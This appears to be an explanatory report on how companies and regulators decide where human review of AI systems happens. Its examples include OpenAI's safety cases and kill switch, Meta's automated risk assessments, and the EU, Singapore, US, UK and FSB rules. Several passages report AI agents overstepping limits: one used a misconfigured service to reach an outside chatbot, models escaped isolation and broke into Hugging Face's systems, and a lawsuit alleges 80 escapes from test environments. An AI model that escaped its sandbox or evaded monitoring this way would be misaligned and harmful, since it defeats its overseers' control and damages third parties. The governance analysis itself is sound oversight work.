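| Use by staff | The internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Training the model to behave as intended, automated classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Outside users and their tasks | Training the model to behave as intended, automated classifiers, investigation afterwards |

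A project's stage is harder to misreport than its level of risk, because a team can hardly dispute whether employees are using the model, while the project's effect on someone's life opportunities is open to argument. The review before staff use matters because staff use gives the model access to the company's own systems, and OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the November document the advisory group *may* check the decision at each stage, which allows reviews without it. The board committee has four members and can halt a release. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's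 chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure.

OpenAI has also started to put a checkpoint before the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The document should ideally be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about the risks. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how leaders would decide on a run:

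1. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's training, its isolation and live monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
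4. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The vetoes block more bad runs but also more good ones, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. The dissent report is probably the most useful part, because it gives the executives a second analysis that the training team didn't write. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

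### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI published those rules during a pause in training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved search found a misconfigured network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused that work until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers.

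Detection was fast, but more than two hours passed between the start of human review and the end of the job. OpenAI now has a system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the shared computing infrastructure, whether or not a researcher wrote a stop function into the program, so the project team no longer decides whether the model can be stopped.

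Making it faster to stop a model doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to stop it. OpenAI also has an automatic rule for this, which pauses the work and alerts security staff whenever monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. In the refund agent's terms, leadership has made the placement decision in advance, and nobody has to approve the stop.

The pause also covered models that had not caused the incident. A project manager can stop one run, but only someone with authority over all the runs can stop them together. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. According to EconoTimes, it has also delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not yet meet its safety standards. These decisions slowed OpenAI down, so they are better evidence of real authority than a written right to veto. However, both pauses followed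 a security failure, so they don't show how the reviews would work when there has been no such failure and a competitor is about to launch.

The new reviews before training and before staff use cover models that checkpoints before release can miss. OpenAI's earlier *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models that the company has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Two months later, OpenAI models escaped isolation during an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a checkpoint at release would never have applied to it.

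Outsiders have few ways to check how well any of this works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is overseeing the business less closely than the agreements intended, and thinks the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to meet that standard. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. If the group is right, the board committee has formal authority to halt a release but depends on management for the information it would need to exercise that authority.

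EconoTimes reported on 18 November, the day OpenAI published its new document, that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped testing environments. The figure is an allegation and is given without the total number of tests, but it suggests that the July and September incidents were far from the only ones.

Central bodies can also loosen requirements. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. A project team could hardly justify such a change on its own. Moving a decision up to executives therefore doesn't guarantee stricter review, since they may feel more pressure from competitors than the team does.

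### Meta's move in the other direction

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Until then, risk assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks them to.

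Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, to make them more consistent, and that human experts would still assess novel or complex issues. The documents NPR saw suggested a wider plan, because Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young users. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

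Meta's argument is reasonable, though at least part of the saving from automation went into lower costs instead of closer review. By the cost rule, a central expert's time is wasted on an update that changes the colour of a button. If Meta automated 90% of its reviews and kept the same staff, its experts could spend ten times as long on each of the rest. But in October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and its chief compliance and privacy officer, Michel Protti, told staff that automation meant the company needed fewer people in some roles.

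The change gave product teams only part of the placement decision. They now control the answers to the questionnaire and the final confirmation that they have met the requirements, but whoever writes the questionnaire and the rules behind it still decides which answers send a project to a person. A team can therefore skip human review by misunderstanding a question as easily as by answering dishonestly.

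### How projects reach a central body, or avoid it

A central office can't review a project it doesn't know about, so most of these procedures depend on an inventory, a list of the company's AI systems with their purposes and owners. Teams bypass the inventory when they use an unregistered tool or add an agent to a product already on the list. The retailer could have its payment software reject requests from any agent without a registration number, which would prevent unregistered agents from paying refunds. Asking people to fill in a form more carefully is unlikely to solve the problem.

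Risk tiers then determine which of the listed projects go to a higher level for review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattack capability. A model in the lowest tier may offer no more help than public sources, while one in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Tiers like these let leadership set the rule once and skip routine cases, but someone still has to rate each project, and a team that rates its own can avoid review by choosing a low tier.

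Some review procedures have project teams rate their own work. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for small companies that build medical AI. In a planning meeting, the development team discusses whether the work can affect people outside the company, such as patients or doctors. If it can't, the work goes ahead "without additional scrutiny". This saves effort in a company with no ethics staff, and the paper advises teams to repeat the process whenever the model changes. But the procedure counts exploratory research as internal, and OpenAI's internal research model broke into another company's systems, so the effect on outsiders depends on what a system can access as well as whom it was built for.

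A team may also honestly underrate its project's risk because it believes in the project. *Mandatory referral* sends certain projects to the central body whatever the team thinks of the risk. The best triggers are facts that someone outside the team can verify, such as whether an agent can change customer records or reach the internet. Teams can still split one project into two that each stay below a limit, so the retailer would have to add up what all the agents in one process can pay out.

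OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A similar rule would be useful for the refund agent, requiring a team to refer the project if it isn't sure of the project's tier. Uncertainty would then lead to more review, whereas under a questionnaire with an optimistic default it would lead to less.

The central office can also audit the low ratings. Suppose the retailer's teams rated 90 AI projects low-risk, and five are really high-risk. If the office audits 20 at random, it has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the five. That helps the office learn whether the questionnaire works, but it may not deter a team in a hurry. A team that underrates its project to avoid a four-week review has only a 22% chance of being audited. Even if a team that is caught must still go through the review,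 the company would have to add a penalty equivalent to more than 14 weeks of delay to make underrating worse, on average, than accepting the review. Automatic checks of what each agent can access would cost less and cover all 90 projects.

### Who can hold up a launch

Referral moves the decision upward only if the central body controls something the team needs. At Meta, risk assessors used to control launches. Budgets give less control over AI projects because a small team can build an agent with money it already has. The retailer's AI office would have more control if it issued the credentials an agent needs to make payments. A team could still get around the office by launching a "pilot" that grows until it handles most claims, unless the credentials have an expiry date and a limit on total payments.

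Naming an executive owner gives the decision to someone who can delay the project. According to 卜淑情, OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a training run directly accountable for its safety case and any incident response, and this counts in performance reviews. That goes further than telling people they are responsible, which made almost no difference to the doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment, but nobody has yet tested whether it works better. An owner with forty agents may approve whatever the teams submit. Ownership can also lapse when the executive changes jobs, so the retailer should require the new owner to approve each agent again.

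Having to accept risks in writing makes it harder to approve a project without thinking about what could go wrong. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If the risks are not acceptable, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The judgement is still "holistic", so leaders have considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable.

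For the refund agent, the head of customer service might accept up to $50,000 a year in wrong payments, provided the error rate stays below 2%. If an audit finds a rate of 3%, the acceptance no longer applies, and the project manager can't keep the agent running by arguing that the extra errors are small. A vague statement such as "the team has reduced the risks to an appropriate level" would let the manager continue. Teams can also present the document for signature a day before launch, when refusing it would be most awkward. The central office could prevent this by refusing to issue payment credentials until a week after the signature.

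### A route for staff to object

The first people to notice a weak checkpoint are often too junior to change it. A clerk who notices that the refund agent keeps misjudging photographs may report this to the project manager, who has promised a launch by the end of the month. Letting the clerk report directly to the central body gets the information past the manager. It also partly addresses the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a manager may withhold information that would lead leadership to overrule them.

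OpenAI has two such routes. The dissent report makes objecting part of someone's job, so that person doesn't need the courage to speak up unasked. The report is much less useful if the training team can pick a sympathetic colleague to write it. The retailer could ask the team that runs its store-credit agent to write one, since that team knows the same kinds of claim and gains nothing from the refund agent's launch. OpenAI also lets any employee propose a safety incident for public disclosure. If people disagree about disclosing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This route applies after something has gone wrong, so it can't stop a launch by itself.

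Employees may not use formal routes for raising objections if they expect to suffer for it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of self-policing. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate, and dismissals can have reasons that the public never learns. Even so, employees will judge a route by what happened to the last person who used it. To encourage its use, a company could tell all staff how many objections it received, how many changed a decision, and whether the people who raised them still work there a year later.

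## What laws and regulators require of deployers and their leaders

Companies such as Meta and OpenAI wrote their own review procedures and can rewrite them. Laws and regulators limit that freedom to very different degrees. The EU's AI Act will bind companies that use AI for certain sensitive purposes, while Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. A White House memo binds US federal agencies, and British financial regulators can penalise individual managers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, publishes guidance that has no legal force.

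| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Where review must happen | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No fixed point, but people must be able to override and stop the system | The companies that supply and use the system |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | At checkpoints that each organisation defines | Leaders, product teams, security teams and users, as the organisation decides |
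| US memo M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | Before launch, during use and on appeal | The official who signs for the risk, and the chief AI officer for waivers |
| UK senior managers regime | In force | No fixed point | Named senior managers, as well as the firm |
| FSB guidance | Not binding | At triggers that each firm sets according to risk | The firm and its responsible staff, under the board's oversight |

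### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between *providers*, which develop an AI system and sell it or put it into service under their own name, and *deployers*, which use one. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or parts of products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. The retailer's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs would be high-risk.

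Article 14 concerns design. The provider must make the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build controls into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias;
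- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

None of this requires a person to approve every output. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so having a recruiter who watches the rankings and can intervene may be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The second check adds little if the second reviewer trusts the first one's judgment.

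Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give those people the support they need. A recruiter who spots a bad ranking but can't put the rejected applicant back on the list would lack that authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system is risky even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

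Because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, the provider partly decides where human review takes place. Suppose a vendor's instructions require a recruiter to read every application that scores within five points of the cut-off. The retailer would have to comply even if it had calculated that a different range would be better. If the retailer built the ranking agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to specify the oversight measures as well as follow them.

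Within the provider's instructions, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities. It doesn't specify whether the board, an AI office or the hiring team chooses the checkpoints. The company answers for a breach, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For smaller companies, the lower figure is the maximum.)

### The delay to December 2027

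Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

Some systems may be exempt from these duties. A high-risk system already on the market or in service on the start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the retailer put its hiring agent into service in November 2027 and never changed the design much, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply to it. A company that replaces the underlying model every few months would find it harder to claim the exemption, but the meaning of "significant changes" is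 open to dispute. The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush launches in the autumn of 2027, when they should be testing their checkpoints.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that every company that provides or deploys AI must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can begin only where member states have set up those authorities. The duty used to be stricter, when companies had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A training course may now be enough to comply, but in the trial of 44 physicians, a 20-hour course did not stop wrong suggestions from misleading doctors.

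The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 haven't started, so there are data on preparation but not on compliance. In the IBM survey that Gibson reports, 41% of executives in the EU said they were accelerating investment in governance ahead of December 2027, and another 35% said they were on track with structured plans. Across all eight countries in the survey, 54% acknowledged gaps in their governance of AI from vendors and partners. Those gaps could become a problem in the EU, where deployers will depend on their providers for usable controls and instructions.

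### How Singapore asks organisations to choose checkpoints

IMDA's framework for AI agents, published on 22 January 2026, is voluntary, so it has no start date. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* sets out the order of work. An organisation first picks suitable uses for agents and limits their autonomy and their access to tools and data. It then defines "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve what the agent does. IMDA suggests four kinds of situation to consider:

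- **High stakes.** The agent is about to change sensitive data or make a final decision in a field such as healthcare.
- **No way back.** It is about to delete data or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour.** It opens a database that has nothing to do with its task.
- **The user's own limits.** It wants to buy something that costs more than the user allowed.

The third item on IMDA's list would help the retailer most, because a limit on the refund amount misses an agent that opens payroll records while handling a $20 claim. The second is too broad, since every refund is a payment and would go to review. At a 2% error rate and a 70% catch rate, reviewing a $20 refund costs $4 and saves at most 28 cents on average. The retailer could use IMDA's list to find possible checkpoints and the cost rule to decide which cases to review there.

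Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* describes a division of duties among an organisation's decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. Contracts with outside suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. For example, the retailer could require its vendor to give notice before changing the model, because the new model may have a different error rate and need a different refund limit. End users have responsibilities too, so organisations should inform and train them. This division of duties does not specify who sets the refund limit.

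IMDA also warns that checkpoints can weaken over time because people may trust a system too much when it has been reliable, according to Fintech News Singapore. The remedies include regular audits and real-time monitoring, according to Mondaq. The framework creates no legal duty, so there is no compliance rate to report. The company cases IMDA has published come from organisations willing to describe their practices, so they can't show how many others have set checkpoints.

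### M-25-21 and the power to waive safeguards

The rules for US federal agencies are much more detailed about who may decide. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, applies to agencies, not private companies. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, including their access to housing, credit or jobs.

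An agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by adding a reviewer, since AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency could still argue that the official's judgement, rather than the AI's output, is the principal basis for the decision. That argument would be weak if officials accepted nearly every recommendation without looking at the evidence, but someone would have to check whether they did.

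Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.
3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
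6. Give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

The memo therefore puts review before launch, during operation and after a contested decision. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision in advance. The word "suitable" lets the agency choose most of the checkpoints. If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

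Before deployment, an official signs to accept the remaining risk. The independent reviewer's comments must reach that official, a requirement similar to the dissent report in OpenAI's procedure. Agencies must allow trained and accountable officials to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", so the official need not be senior, and a programme manager might sign for an ordinary system.

Waivers have to come from higher up. The chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific application after making a written assessment of its risks. The officer must find that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. No one else can take this decision on the officer's behalf. The officer must then:

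- report the scope, justification and evidence to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver;
- track all waivers centrally and reassess them if conditions change significantly;
- certify every year that each waiver is still valid.

The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or declare that it has none, subject to law and government policy. It must do the same when it decides that a use on the memo's list of presumed high-impact purposes doesn't meet the definition. A private company could easily copy this arrangement. If the retailer's chief AI officer exempted an agent from a required checkpoint, staff could look up who had done so and why, and the exemption would lapse after a year unless the officer renewed it.

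The officer's other duties may conflict with this one. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that recasts chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Someone whose job is to promote AI may be too willing to find that a safeguard obstructs critical operations. Reporting to the budget office offers some protection, although the same memo directs agencies to adopt AI faster.

Pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The memo does not limit how many cases a pilot can cover or how many months it can last. Agencies must track pilot certifications centrally, but they must publish summaries only for waivers and determinations that a use is not high-impact.

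The publication rule lets outsiders count each agency's waivers. A low count would be hard to interpret by itself, because an agency with no waivers may follow all seven practices or may have classed few of its systems as high-impact. Researchers would also need the number of high-impact systems, the uses the agency decided to leave out, and the pilots. Even then, they would know whether the agency had documented its oversight, but not how many errors its reviewers catch.

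### Named managers in British finance

The UK's senior managers regime regulates people rather than particular systems or checkpoints. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other regulated financial firms. People in the most senior roles need the regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulators can take action against that manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

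A manager can delegate work under this regime but remains answerable for overseeing it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed IT migration. Abarca had not made sure that TSB adequately checked whether its supplier was ready. The migration did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI lending agent escalates difficult cases would be taking a similar risk.

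The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI through existing frameworks. So the senior managers regime doesn't specify which of a bank's loan decisions need human review, but the responsible manager has to be able to justify the bank's choice. Ropes & Gray advises firms to have evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

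Members of Parliament have questioned this approach. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) covers the Treasury Committee's inquiry into whether the regulators are doing enough about AI risks. In May 2026, a month after the committee published the regulators' replies, the FCA asked firms what good AI deployment looks like. It was developing guidance on good and poor practice, so there was not yet a clear standard for judging how well firms review AI.

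Making named managers responsible works best when one person clearly controls the activity. An AI lending agent could fall under the head of retail banking, the executive in charge of technology and the chief risk officer, and each could reasonably believe that one of the others had checked the review limit. The bank can prevent this by writing the decision about where to place human review into one manager's statement of responsibilities. Regulators' expectations seem to influence British companies. In IBM's survey, UK executives cited them more often than any other driver of investment in AI governance, though only 27% did so.

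### Regulators' doubts about checking individual outputs

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB warned that having people oversee individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used generative AI.

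The warning makes sense for errors that can't be seen in any single output. Suppose a lending agent refuses 12% of applicants from one district and 6% of similar applicants from another. A reviewer who reads one refusal at a time may find each one reasonable. Someone responsible for the whole process would compare the two rates, and could then change the agent, the data or the point at which review happens.

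The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper of June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still includes human approval of every decision among its six forms of oversight. The others are intervention only where necessary, high-level command over an agent's autonomy, a "kill switch", monitoring by AI that alerts people to problems, and "contestability", which lets customers appeal decisions such as a refused loan. The paper says that checking every decision might be appropriate when approving health insurance claims, because accuracy matters more than speed. Cigna's doctors formally gave that kind of approval, but they spent only 1.2 seconds on each claim.

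For agents that move money, the FSB suggests requiring approval from one or two people above a certain value. It also suggests that firms restrict agents' direct access to payment systems and define when a system should switch from one form of oversight to another. For example, a bank might let an agent pay small claims alone, but have a person approve every claim again if an audit found an error rate above 2%. The FSB also wants staff who did not help design a system to monitor it after launch. Under this advice, a project team could still decide where to place the checkpoints, but its members could not monitor the system themselves.

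The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. Its recommendations on agents are stronger than those in the June draft, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more closely. It also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A reviewer used to supervising junior staff may therefore look for errors in the wrong places.

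Together, the officials' remarks and the guidance support human approval for selected risky actions, with someone accountable for the overall results. The FSB's June paper states that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. Firms can choose among the paper's practices, and the final version is too recent for useful data on whether firms have adopted it.

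### Whether legal duties move the decision upward

Legal duties could move decisions about where to place human review to leadership by changing who in the company suffers from an error. A hiring team loses little when its agent wrongly rejects an applicant, so it may not want to pay for review. A fine of 3% of turnover would hurt the whole company, and a penalty under the senior managers regime would hurt the manager personally. Both give leaders a reason to look at checkpoints they might otherwise leave to the team.

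The rules send fewer decisions up to senior leaders than this suggests. The AI Act lets companies organise oversight internally, and the senior managers regime allows delegation. M-25-21 reserves waivers for the chief AI officer but has lower-level officials accept ordinary risks, which is close to management by exception in Garicano's model. The FSB's guidance involves leaders the most. According to the law firm Freshfields, it gives boards and senior management detailed responsibilities, such as defining clear boundaries for AI use, but firms don't have to follow it.

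Leaders also have limited time. A senior manager responsible for 200 AI applications who spends two hours a week on them has about half an hour a year for each. Project teams would therefore still choose most of the checkpoints, though the manager would be accountable for them.

In IBM's survey, 98% of companies had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Boards with this responsibility but no such estimate have formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, but may lack the information they need for real authority. The survey can't show whether legal duties caused boards to take on this responsibility, since many might have done so anyway.

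The EU's delay gives researchers a chance to test whether the law moves decisions about human review to more senior people. They could ask companies now who last changed the review rules for their hiring and credit systems, and ask again in 2028. They could compare the answers with those for similar systems outside the high-risk list, such as refund agents. If decisions moved to more senior people for the high-risk systems but not for the others, the law would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to start before companies reorganise for the deadline, and some companies already have.

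### Reviewers in name only

The main objection to these duties is that a company can satisfy them on paper by appointing someone to approve what the AI has already decided. Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim denial they signed, even though California already required a qualified professional to make the decision.

Nominal review is much cheaper than careful review. Suppose the retailer's hiring agent rejects 20,000 applicants a year. Spending six minutes reviewing each rejection, at $40 an hour, costs $80,000. Spending 20 seconds on each costs about $4,400 and leaves the same approvals in the log. If a regulator would fine the company $500,000 for nominal review, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of getting caught is above 15% a year. For a fine near the AI Act's €15 million maximum, that threshold falls to about 0.5%, but regulators may seldom impose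 the maximum for a first offence.

Companies should find it harder to defend a nominal reviewer under the AI Act than under a rule that only requires a human decision. Authorities will be able to ask whether the recruiter had the competence, authority and support that Article 26 requires. Having only twenty seconds per application would be strong evidence of too little support. The FSB's draft is more direct. It describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it suggests checking whether reviewers are effective and using performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions.

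One of those checks is to investigate reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends. A company would have to apply it carefully, because good reviewers of a good agent also approve nearly everything. A clerk who catches 70% of errors at a 2% error rate, and never rejects a correct claim, approves 98.6% of claims. With 60 claims a day, that clerk would approve every claim on about 43% of days. Over a five-day week, the chance of approving all 300 falls to about 1.5%, so a week without a single rejection deserves a closer look. However, a careless clerk who rejects one claim a day at random would pass this check.

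Personal accountability could make the problem better or worse. A senior manager who has to show they took reasonable steps may insist on knowing how many errors reviewers catch. Or they may collect signatures, training certificates and policy documents instead, which are easier to gather and to present after something goes wrong. Liu and Wu's experiment doesn't settle this, because its doctors were responsible only for single cases, while the senior managers regime puts responsibility on people who can change reviewers' workload, pay and authority.

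Which of these happens probably depends on the evidence that regulators request. A company can get by with a nominal reviewer if regulators ask only whether a person approved each decision. It has to find out whether its review works if they also ask for time per case, overturned decisions and the results of tests with planted errors. None of the rules compared here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or requires a company to plant errors.
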